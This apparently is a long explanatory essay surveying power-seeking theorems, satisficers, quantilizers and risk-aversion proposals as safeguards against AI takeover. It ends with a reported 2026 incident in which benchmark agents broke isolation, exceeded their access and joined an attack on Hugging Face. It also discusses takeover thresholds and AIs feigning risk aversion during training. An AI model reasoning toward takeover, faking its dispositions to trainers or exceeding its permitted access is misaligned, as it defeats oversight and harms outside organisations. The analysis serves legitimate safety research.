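In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to long sequences of choices. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model for AIs that learn from rewards. It has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and the agent's action in one state determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead the agent looks. When γ is near 0, the agent cares only about the next step, and when γ is near 1, it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

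They define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent earns starting from state s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

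"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses a main example in which an agent can shut down permanently, go left or go right. The right side has two states, and the agent can stay in either for as long as it likes. The left side also has two, but the agent can stay in only one and must leave the other after a single step. Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right side has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The left side has a power of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is about 7/12 for a far-sighted agent, because an agent that prefers the state it can't stay in can be there only every other step.

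The theorem doesn't need uniform rewards, which are an arbitrary choice. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider the family of functions that assign the same rewards to different states. "Most" reward functions favour going right if, in every such family, at least as many functions favour right as left. The proof swaps the rewards of the two sides. For example, a function that gives a reward of 1 to both left-hand states and 0 to everything else sends the agent left, but after the swap it sends the agent right. The swap turns every function that favours left into one that favours right, but some functions that favour right can't be produced this way, so functions that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right. The proof requires that the right side contain a copy of everything the left side offers, and that the agent can reach those states only through the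 choice in question.

A more widely applicable theorem shows that an agent maximising its average reward over an unlimited future tends to end up in whichever part of its environment has more places to stay. Suppose the agent could remain forever in any of 1,000 states, one of which is being switched off. If the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that being switched off has the highest reward is only one in 1,000. The same reasoning shows that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death in Pac-Man, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

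An action can lead to more power and still be the wrong one for most goals, so these results aren't tautologies, even though power here means being well placed to get what one wants. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. This is possible because power measures how much an agent could get on average, not how often an action is best.

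The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and they cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. They write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others.

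Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much depends on what counts as a separate state. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything on the left and the right, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. If real AIs would behave like this, developers could make them safe by offering them a Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally, we can't learn much about its behaviour by counting states.

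A defender could reply that we should count only states that differ in ways the agent might care about. If its goals concern the world outside its own computer, Dreamland and being switched off each count as one outcome, while staying active gives access to many. This reply is reasonable, and probably gives the right answer for an AI that wants paperclips. But it adds an assumption about what the agent wants, and much of the theorem's appeal was that it didn't need such an assumption.

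### Stripping a region the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that represents resources directly. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Having more resources never removes an option. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state, and the agent always finds the best possible strategy.

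They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back whatever resources it borrows and at some point yields more. Building solar panels is an example, since panels eventually return more energy than it takes to make them. They prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region and could have a cheap lunch there without disturbing an optimal strategy elsewhere, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region. They also prove that if those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, *every* optimal strategy takes some.

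The third theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region where people live. Suppose the region's fate can change the agent's utility by at most 10 units. If resources from there would raise the utility it gets elsewhere by 15 units, every optimal strategy takes some of them. If they would add only 5, the theorem gives no prediction.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't claim that this is surprising. They were answering critics who thought that powerful machines would leave people alone because space has far more resources. Those resources give a machine no reason to ignore the Earth unless stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. They estimate that an average square metre of land holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter and receives another 10⁷ joules from sunlight every day.

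"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates the model with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which permanently destroys the bit, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by region. If the human region has a weight of zero and there are enough 0s elsewhere to turn into 1s, the agent burns all the bits in the human region, or all but one. If the weight is positive, it turns some of the region's bits into 1s and burns others. In both cases it leaves almost no 0s in the region, regardless of what the inhabitants would have preferred.

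The general theorems are weaker than this example suggests. They establish only that the agent does *something* in the region that yields new resources, and a single solar panel would be enough to satisfy them. In the bit universe, the agent strips nearly everything because every additional unit of energy has a use. An agent with a goal it could fully meet might stop much earlier. The model also treats other agents as just part of the environment and assumes that the optimal agent predicts their reactions perfectly.

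Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the AI's designers would presumably choose the weights. They could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. He also points out that sacrificing one place for another is an old problem in ethics, and that philosophers have proposed many remedies, such as constraints that no gain can outweigh.

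However, a large weight wouldn't be enough. An agent that cared enormously about the number of 1s in the human region would still rearrange it, and the people there might not want 1s. They need the agent to value the region roughly as they do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely by default because human preferences are complicated. As Thorstad notes, that is a separate claim about AI design that their theorems don't support.

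### Power as a set of lotteries

Both models assume a good deal about the agent's environment and the form of its goals. Tarsney tries to assume less. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, where some branches are its own choices and others are random, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which gives the probability of each outcome. The agent's power is the set of lotteries it can bring about. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are random in the sense described earlier, except that it can't value every outcome equally, because then it would have no goals.

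Suppose such an agent must choose between a more powerful and a less powerful position. Tarsney calls power weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. These must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets his conditions. Whether they do depends on what "more powerful" means, and he considers four versions:

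| Notion of power | What the more powerful position offers | Strongest form of convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to adjust each one slightly in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | As inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
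| Permuted interiority | As interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

For example, suppose there are three outcomes and the weaker position offers only an equal chance of each. In a case of inclusion, the stronger position might also let the agent raise the probability of the first outcome to 1/2 and lower the others to 1/4 each. Agents that value the first outcome above the average of the other two gain from this option, and the rest can ignore it. In a case of interiority, the agent could instead raise the probability of whichever outcome it liked to 1/2, so every agent that prefers some outcomes to others would gain.

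In real choices, one option seldom offers everything the other does and more, so Tarsney also considers relabelling the outcomes. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, it shouldn't matter *which* outcomes a position puts within reach. But relabelling makes the prediction weaker. Suppose going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes A, B and C. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels A and B, going down offers everything that going up does plus one extra lottery. Yet an agent that prefers A to B goes up and one that prefers B to A goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't change this, because the only agents that would choose it would go down anyway.

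Several of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list fit these definitions. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, so if it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it more power in the sense of inclusion. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power come closer to interiority, since they help with almost any end, although Tarsney admits that this involves a lot of idealisation.

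### Ten outcomes and absolute power

Tarsney proves that there is no single scale of power on which any two positions can be compared and a random agent always tends towards the higher one. His proof uses two kinds of power that appeal to different agents.

In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of the ten outcomes, which leaves the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/12, or 1/4, which leaves the others with 1/12 each. Suppose the agent values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. In the first position, it rules out the tenth and has an expected utility of 1. In the second, the tenth still has a probability of 1/12, so the agent's expected utility is 11/12, and it prefers the first position.

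An agent that is content with only one of the ten outcomes gets an expected utility of 1/9 from ruling out one of the nine bad ones and 1/4 from boosting the good one, so it prefers the power to boost. Each agent's exception could be any of the ten outcomes, so neither example favours an outcome in advance. Most agents will want a veto if most are easy to please, and the power to boost if most are hard to please. We can't say which position a random agent will tend to choose without knowing something about agents of its kind.

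Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, removes the difficulty because it includes both of the others:

| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can boost one outcome | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content with nine of the ten | 1 | 11/12 | 1 |
| Content with only one | 1/9 | 1/4 | 1 |

No agent of this sort ranks anything above absolute power. Absolute power is impossible in practice, but expected utility changes smoothly as the set of available lotteries changes, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore concludes that nearly absolute power would tempt most agents. His prediction is weaker when the agent has many rivals, because it must then choose between limited kinds of power that may be impossible to rank.

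Both agents rank absolute power highest, but they also differ greatly in how much they would risk for it. Suppose they must gamble to get it, and losing means an outcome worth 0. If the hard-to-please agent could otherwise boost one outcome, it should accept up to a 75% chance of losing, which would make it dangerous. The agent that is content with nine outcomes wouldn't be dangerous if it can already rule out the tenth, because it shouldn't then accept any risk.

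More power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. They all have absolute power over the pizza at once. When agents want different things and refuse to defer, power depends at least partly on who can stop whom. Tarsney leaves to future work the question of when an agent that seeks power would also seek to disempower others.

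### An agent that cares how it gets there

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also starts from an agent with random desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion, mainly because he lets the agent care about its own actions. In the models so far, two routes to the same outcome are equally good. Gallow thinks this assumption matters, because an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to take over the world. So he treats "carry on calculating" and "take over first, then calculate" as different outcomes, each with its own random value.

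Gallow then proves that in any one-off choice between two actions, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whether the choice is between seizing resources and leaving them or between surviving and shutting down. Tarsney reaches a different conclusion about survival only because he assumes that an agent could survive, do nothing, and get the same lottery as if it had died. Gallow treats being alive and idle as a different outcome from being dead, and the agent might care which it gets.

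Gallow does find three tendencies when there are more options or later choices. One is that the agent is somewhat more likely to pick actions that leave less to chance, at least if its values for outcomes follow a normal distribution. The expected utility of an action with many possible results averages many random values, so it tends to be middling, while an action with a predictable result is more often the best available, or the worst. The effect can be small. In his illustration, the agent picks the most predictable of three actions about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

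The agent also tends to prefer actions that lead to more choices later. Gallow imagines a game in which, each day, the agent can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next day's prize. It will probably wait on the first day, because its favourite is probably among the many prizes still to come. This works like the example of the two doors with more prizes behind the blue one.

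The third tendency is for the agent to keep its present desires. Suppose it will choose between A and B, either with its current desires or after a change that would make it choose A. If it keeps its desires, it can choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves it only one. If the values it currently assigns to these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the more general idea that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

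Gallow finds no such tendency to survive or acquire resources. A preference for options that leave more choices later can even make an agent less likely to survive. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it lives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

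He also distinguishes between being more likely to do one thing than another and being likely to do it. Someone who has to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Similarly, an agent might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either.

Gallow's random agent is strange, though, because it cares as much about whether it interrupts its calculation as about anything the calculation could achieve. Companies mostly want AIs that produce results, and an AI that cared mainly about results would be closer to Tarsney's agent. But developers also train AIs to follow rules about their own conduct. Tarsney accepts that if an agent might have a strong aversion to seeking power, we can't be certain that it will seek any. He suggests that the general tendency could still survive, because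 an aversion is no more likely than an attraction if we know nothing about the agent. But we do know that developers train some AIs not to grab power, and in those AIs an aversion is surely more likely.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Bostrom argues that if something would help with many goals, many agents would pursue it. Gallow objects that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad also distinguishes what would help agents from what they would pursue, and adds that the argument for takeover needs the stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

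Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, but far fewer rob banks. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the prospect rather unappealing.

None of the theorems proves the strongest claim without further assumptions. Turner and colleagues come closest with their result on shutdown avoidance. However, Thorstad argues that this result belongs to a later stage of the argument, because it explains why people would find it hard to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, not why an AI would try. An agent might avoid shutdown so that it can save the whales, for example. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an agent that strips the Earth of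 resources, but their result depends on assuming that the agent cares too little about what happens there to leave it alone.

Defenders can fairly reply that Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because of his other final goals, and that the argument is about an AI that lacks them. An agent with random utilities would be very unlikely to have anything like his respect for the law and other people. If the robbery were certain to succeed and nothing in the robber's values counted against it, robbing the bank would be rational.

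Thorstad replies that slightly wrong goals aren't enough to make an AI dangerous. It must give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. He accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one case, an agent rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But these were very simple systems, and he thinks language models are less prone to such errors because they understand what people mean much better.

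As support, Thorstad says he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. This isn't strong evidence, for the reason MIRI gives about ethics tests. But he is right that the step from somewhat wrong goals to catastrophically wrong ones needs an argument, and no theorem about random goals provides one.

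### Goals that nobody picked at random

Garfinkel's point about car parts applies to the theorems too, because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. When Turner and colleagues write that most reward functions favour an action, they are counting rearrangements of the same rewards. Thorstad asks what we can infer from this about a particular agent, such as a man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, so half of the possible arrangements favour robbery. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the arrangements favour a crime. But he is no more likely to commit one, because no plausible change in his upbringing would have rearranged his values that way.

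Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage power-seeking. In a later paper that Thorstad quotes, Turner and the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent. If so, they argue, most settings would produce agents that tend to seek power. Even if they are right, no developer would use most of the settings they count.

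Defenders can still rely on Tarsney's premise that developers would find it hard to be confident they had trained out a tendency to seek power. He adds that the exact probability hardly matters, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about. This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the chance is close to 50%.

So premise 3 is close to true for an agent that cares only about outcomes and can get the extra resources without giving anything up. It can ignore whatever it doesn't need, so absolute power is at least as good for it as anything else. We can infer much less from the premise about an agent that must give something up to get the resources, because whether they are worth it depends on its goals, its other options and its chances of success. If taking the resources would make people suffer, it also depends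 on how much the agent cares about those people.

Training could make an AI want resources more than a random agent does, if it rewards gathering money and computing power early in a long project, or less, if it penalises taking more than a task requires. Gallow concludes that we can't settle this by reasoning alone and have to find out what AIs want, if they want anything.

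## Whether limited goals would prevent a takeover

### Counting the same paperclips again

Even an AI whose goal takes very few resources to fulfil might always have a use for more. Bostrom discusses this case in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI's only goal is to make a million paperclips. After making them, it still can't be completely sure that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted, some of the paperclips may be faulty, or its memory of making them may be false. Since it has no other goal, checking again is always slightly better than doing nothing. It might keep building sensors and computers to check until it had used as much of the universe as an AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible.

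The AI will do another round of checking whenever

Δp × V > c

Here Δp is how much the round would raise its probability of success, V is how much it values success, and c is the value it gives up by carrying out the round, in the same units as V. In Bostrom's example c is zero, so any increase in that probability is enough.

Even a small downside to checking changes this a lot. Suppose success is worth 100 units, the AI is already 99.9% sure of it, and each round of checking removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt but uses up 0.01 units. The first round raises the probability to 99.99%, a gain of 0.09 units, so the AI does it. The next would gain only 0.009 units, so the AI stops. If each round used up a millionth as much, the AI would still do only seven.

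However, the AI has to count the right downsides. An AI that doesn't care about living things would not count the loss of the biosphere. If its designers made it count the electricity it uses, it might build another machine to do the checking and ignore that machine's electricity.

Besides recounting, the AI could make success more certain by taking over, since people might otherwise melt the paperclips down for scrap. Suppose the goal has a 99.999% chance of success if the AI leaves people alone and 99.9999% after a successful takeover, but only 90% after a failed one, because angry people might destroy the paperclips. The AI then has a motive for takeover, but a very weak one. By the earlier formula, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of winning exceeds (0.99999 − 0.9)/(0.999999 − 0.9), or about 99.99%.

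An AI that hasn't made its paperclips yet could have a much stronger motive to take over. If it has a 10% chance of finishing before people switch it off, and no chance after a failed takeover, any attempt with a much better than 10% chance of success is worthwhile. A limited goal is therefore reassuring mainly when the AI can expect to fulfil it peacefully.

### Settling for good enough

Designers could also end the checking by setting a level of success that is good enough for the AI, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong considers an AI that assigns one unit of utility to each paperclip and is content with an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, it has reached that target and doesn't need to make more or count them again.

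Armstrong objects that a satisficer might reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser or by building one. A maximiser's expected utility is at least as high as that of an agent that sometimes settles for less. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting its code is easy, the rewrite may be the simplest way to reach the target.

In one example from the discussion under Armstrong's post, a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so her expected winnings are only 8.5. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would turn down the nine and get ten, and her expected winnings would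 be exactly nine.

Sally could get the same result by choosing a whole strategy in advance and sticking to it, without changing permanently. A satisficer that already has a harmless way to reach its target neither gains nor loses anything by becoming a maximiser, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which of several acceptable plans it will choose. It might build a self-replicating factory that fills the order and then keeps running. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a very good way to rule out such plans. This seems too strong, since a satisficer that took the first acceptable plan it thought of would often choose an ordinary one, although it would be unwise to rely on that.

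Another version puts the limit inside the utility function, so that paperclips after the ninth are worth nothing. This removes some odd behaviour, such as Armstrong's satisficer being content with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips because the expected number is ten. Under capped utility, that gamble is worth almost nothing. But an AI with capped utility is still a maximiser, so it has the same reason to keep recounting.

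### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a specific rule for choosing among good plans, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one at random according to the base distribution. Seizing every steel mill might rank very high, but the quantilizer will rarely choose it if very few humans would.

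The rule guarantees that expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm from the base distribution, because each action the quantilizer keeps becomes at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. If people in the same position would do something catastrophic one time in a billion, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% would do so at most one time in 10 million. This guarantee holds even if nobody specifies in advance what the catastrophe might be. Taylor's rule also partly answers Armstrong's objection, because a quantilizer will rarely build a maximiser if people in its position would rarely build one.

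The guarantee gets weaker as the AI gets more useful. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a certain cancer, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find such a plan reliably. The guarantee then allows up to a billion times the human rate of catastrophe, so it offers no protection if the human rate is one in a billion.

A sequence of choices causes a similar problem. If a quantilizer picks each step of a ten-step plan from the top 10%, a particular plan can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that much depends on the base distribution chosen. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a 2026 reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

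A quantilizer might be a good way to get somewhat better work than people usually produce, but it offers much less protection when we want the superhuman achievements that make AGI attractive.

### Deadlines

Carlsmith's hypothetical AI that wants coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer. A deadline also removes the reason to keep recounting, since an AI that has to make a million paperclips by midnight has no use for a bigger computer to check its count tomorrow.

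Telling an AI to do something "as soon as possible" doesn't set a deadline in this sense. Gallow argues that gathering resources would only delay an AI whose sole goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. That seems right before the delivery, but afterwards the AI could still use more resources to make sure that it had really delivered the milk.

Impatience doesn't necessarily stop expansion either. An agent that discounts the future exponentially values resources less the later they arrive, but Bostrom points out that it could still keep sending probes forever. The agent would now place almost no value on what a probe launched in 100 million years might gather, but it would care just as little about the resources the launch would use.

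MIRI's hypothetical superintelligence thinks ten thousand times as fast as people, so it could do about five weeks of human thinking in five minutes. Slow physical processes would still make a takeover in five minutes very hard, but a one-year deadline would be much less reassuring.

Strict deadlines also make an AI less useful. Most people would accept coffee a second late if it were much better, and most investors would rather have a large profit after 13 months than a small one after 12. Developers who want an AI to use judgement about such trade-offs may have to let it care about what happens later. Perhaps they could give it a long series of separate short tasks, but this would work only if it didn't care about future tasks while doing the present one. Otherwise it would have the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to avoid being switched off. Even a short-sighted AI could help a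 more patient one take over, if the patient one rewarded it quickly enough.

### Making the gamble unattractive

An AI could always want more resources and still be unwilling to gamble for them. Suppose its utility from an amount of resources x is

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k)

where k is a fixed amount, such as $100. Utility keeps rising with x but never reaches 1. A guaranteed amount equal to k is worth 0.63, and one equal to 10k is worth 0.99995. If a failed takeover would leave the AI with nothing, an attempt with a 90% chance of success has an expected utility of at most 0.9. An AI with a guaranteed 10k therefore refuses, and it would go on refusing until its chance of failure fell below about one in 22,000.

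By contrast, an AI whose utility is proportional to its resources would gamble a guaranteed millionth of everything whenever its chance of taking the rest exceeded one in a million. Both AIs prefer more to less, so both satisfy premise 3, but they differ in how much they would risk, as Tarsney's two kinds of agent do.

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AIs to have roughly this utility function and then paying them. They argue that a misaligned AI might rebel because people would modify it or shut it down as soon as it started to pursue its real goals, which leaves it with nothing to lose, and that a salary would give it something to lose. They hope developers will succeed in giving AIs good goals, and see risk aversion as a second line of defence in case developers fail.

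Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it. If k is $100, the payment x must satisfy

0.51 × (1 − exp(−x/100)) > 0.5

which requires x to exceed 100 × ln 51, or just over $393. Thornley and MacAskill round this up to $394, which is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. An AI with utility proportional to its resources would demand more than 98% of the universe on the same terms.

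k can vary a great deal. With k at $1 million, the payment would be $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for superhuman work. A much smaller k would make the AI too cautious, and it might prefer stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success to a 51% chance of $394. Under the proposed function, an AI's attitude to a given gamble also doesn't depend on how much it already owns, so it wouldn't become bolder as it got richer, and its trainers could tell whether it had chosen correctly without knowing its wealth.

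The scheme works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. No salary would be enough for an AI that was 99% sure its takeover would succeed but only 95% sure of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and expect the deals to work mainly with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their real goals and help align the stronger ones.

Critics reply that the scheme might only delay a takeover until the AI was almost certain to succeed. A bolder AI might try too early and fail, which would warn people, but relying on such a warning is risky because the early attempt might succeed. A cautious AI could more safely show its developers something about what it wanted, for example by spending its wages on paperclips.

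Another criticism is that people can pay for good work only if they can recognise it, and safety research is hard to judge. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for it years later, when its quality is clearer. A five-year delay would raise the $394 to about $633. It is less clear what to do about an AI that only pretends to be risk-averse during training. They argue that risk aversion is easier to teach than good values, because trainers can calculate the right answer to any gamble and the AI's other goals don't have to be right. That seems plausible, but a bold AI that understood its situation could also calculate the right answers and give them to seem risk-averse.

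Caution learned from small gambles would also have to carry over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to make cautious choices when the stakes were low. In imaginary gambles with astronomical stakes, the model chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the most successful methods. The caution carried over partially across 98 orders of magnitude, which is impressive, but an AI with several opportunities to take over would have to refuse all of them. Zhang and colleagues don't consider their results consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

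Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried teaching a general character instead. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained four models to behave as if the description were always in front of them. They then varied the test's form, for example by hiding the decision in a larger task or replacing numerical probabilities with words. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. On two of Google's Gemma models, the older training methods did at least as well. One Gemma model became so cautious that it turned down every good bet in a test of close decisions.

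All four models also became more inclined to choose smaller, immediate rewards. This unintended effect might make a long takeover plan less attractive. In both studies the models chose between imaginary prizes, which is weak evidence about what a much more capable AI would do with a real opportunity.

### Leaving people a small share

An AI that wanted nearly everything might still leave something for people. *But why would the AI kill us?* assumes an AI wholly indifferent to people, but one trained on human writing might care about them a little. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another LessWrong post, argues that slight concern could be enough. People would probably not want to wipe out a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if preserving it were safe and took very few resources, and a superintelligence might feel much the same about humanity. It would take almost all the reachable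 galaxies and leave people a small share, in which they might live very well.

The share of resources an AI would need to leave for humans could be tiny. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a swarm of collectors around the Sun could leave a gap for it and lose very little energy. If working around people delayed the AI's expansion by ten years, Ord's figures imply that it would lose only about one in 500 million of the galaxies it could reach. A patient AI that valued human survival more than those galaxies would accept the delay.

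An AI might not spare humanity even if doing so took very little of its resources. One commenter under the post recalls Yudkowsky's analogy that the sunlight Earth needs would be to the AI what a few dollars are to a billionaire, and most people can't get a billionaire to give them even that. Others answer that people do spend money on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be plenty for humanity. Both comparisons are fair. Billionaires give to causes they happen to care about, so the question is whether the AI would care about human survival.

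Timing could also matter more than the total resources needed to spare humanity. Earth has only a tiny share of the lightcone's resources, but they are the first ones the AI could use. An impatient AI, or one racing against a rival, might strip the planet before its slight concern for people made any difference. The post's author suggests in the comments that a particularly stingy AI might let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, which would preserve humanity's future in some sense but would not save the people alive today.

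If the AI spared everyone, the result would still be a catastrophe by the definition used here, because people would have permanently lost control. They would survive only as long as the AI allowed it, and they could never use most of the resources they might otherwise have had. Someone who mostly cares about people now alive might still think this a fairly good outcome, but someone who hoped humanity's descendants would fill the galaxies would think almost everything had been lost.

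A milder case is harder to classify. An AI might launch a single self-replicating probe and then switch itself off. People would keep full control of the Earth but lose nearly all of the lightcone.

### Harm without expansion

An AI that doesn't take over the lightcone can still be extremely unsafe, as in the 2021 objection about an AGI that blows up the Earth. Some of the limits that discourage expansion could also cause harm. Thornley and MacAskill describe a risk-averse AI whose only final goal is human welfare. It might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a future far worse than extinction. They advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unrestricted pursuit of welfare, and prefer AIs that respect rules and follow instructions.

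Deadlines have a similar weakness, because an AI that cares about nothing after Friday has no reason to avoid causing harm after that. If people asked it to eliminate a crop pest by then, it might release an engineered microbe that caused a worldwide famine the following year. This could happen even if the AI had no interest in power or other planets and did exactly what they asked.

An AI could also pursue a modest goal in a terrible way. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, recounts his example in which people ask an AI to make them smile and it interferes with their facial muscles. The AI could do this to everyone without needing anything from beyond Earth.

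The same notes describe what Bostrom calls mind crime. To learn about human psychology, an AI might run detailed simulations of people, who might be conscious, and destroy them when it had finished. It could do this without trying to leave its computer or harming anyone outside. Whether this could be a catastrophe depends partly on whether the deaths of simulated people count.

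## What current AI systems do when more resources or access would help

Gallow concluded that we have to find out what AIs want by observing them, and by 2026 there were AI agents to observe. These are language models that companies now run on long tasks, which the models work through on their own by running commands and using other software. The people in charge of an agent decide which files, passwords and networks it may use. In several cases in 2026, agents went beyond those limits, and a few broke into other organisations' computers.

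These cases might be early examples of instrumental convergence, with agents seeking information, money, accounts and allies because these help with almost any goal. Or they might be shortcuts taken by systems that were trying to finish one task, had no lasting desire for resources, and could learn to avoid them. Under both interpretations the agents took access as a means to an end, but the interpretations differ on how long the motive lasts, how much an agent would take, and whether training can remove the behaviour.

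### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case was in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

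Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another independent organisation. They found that the trouble usually began with agents whose task had no solution. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way, though they didn't intend this. Agents given one of these targets looked for another way to pass.

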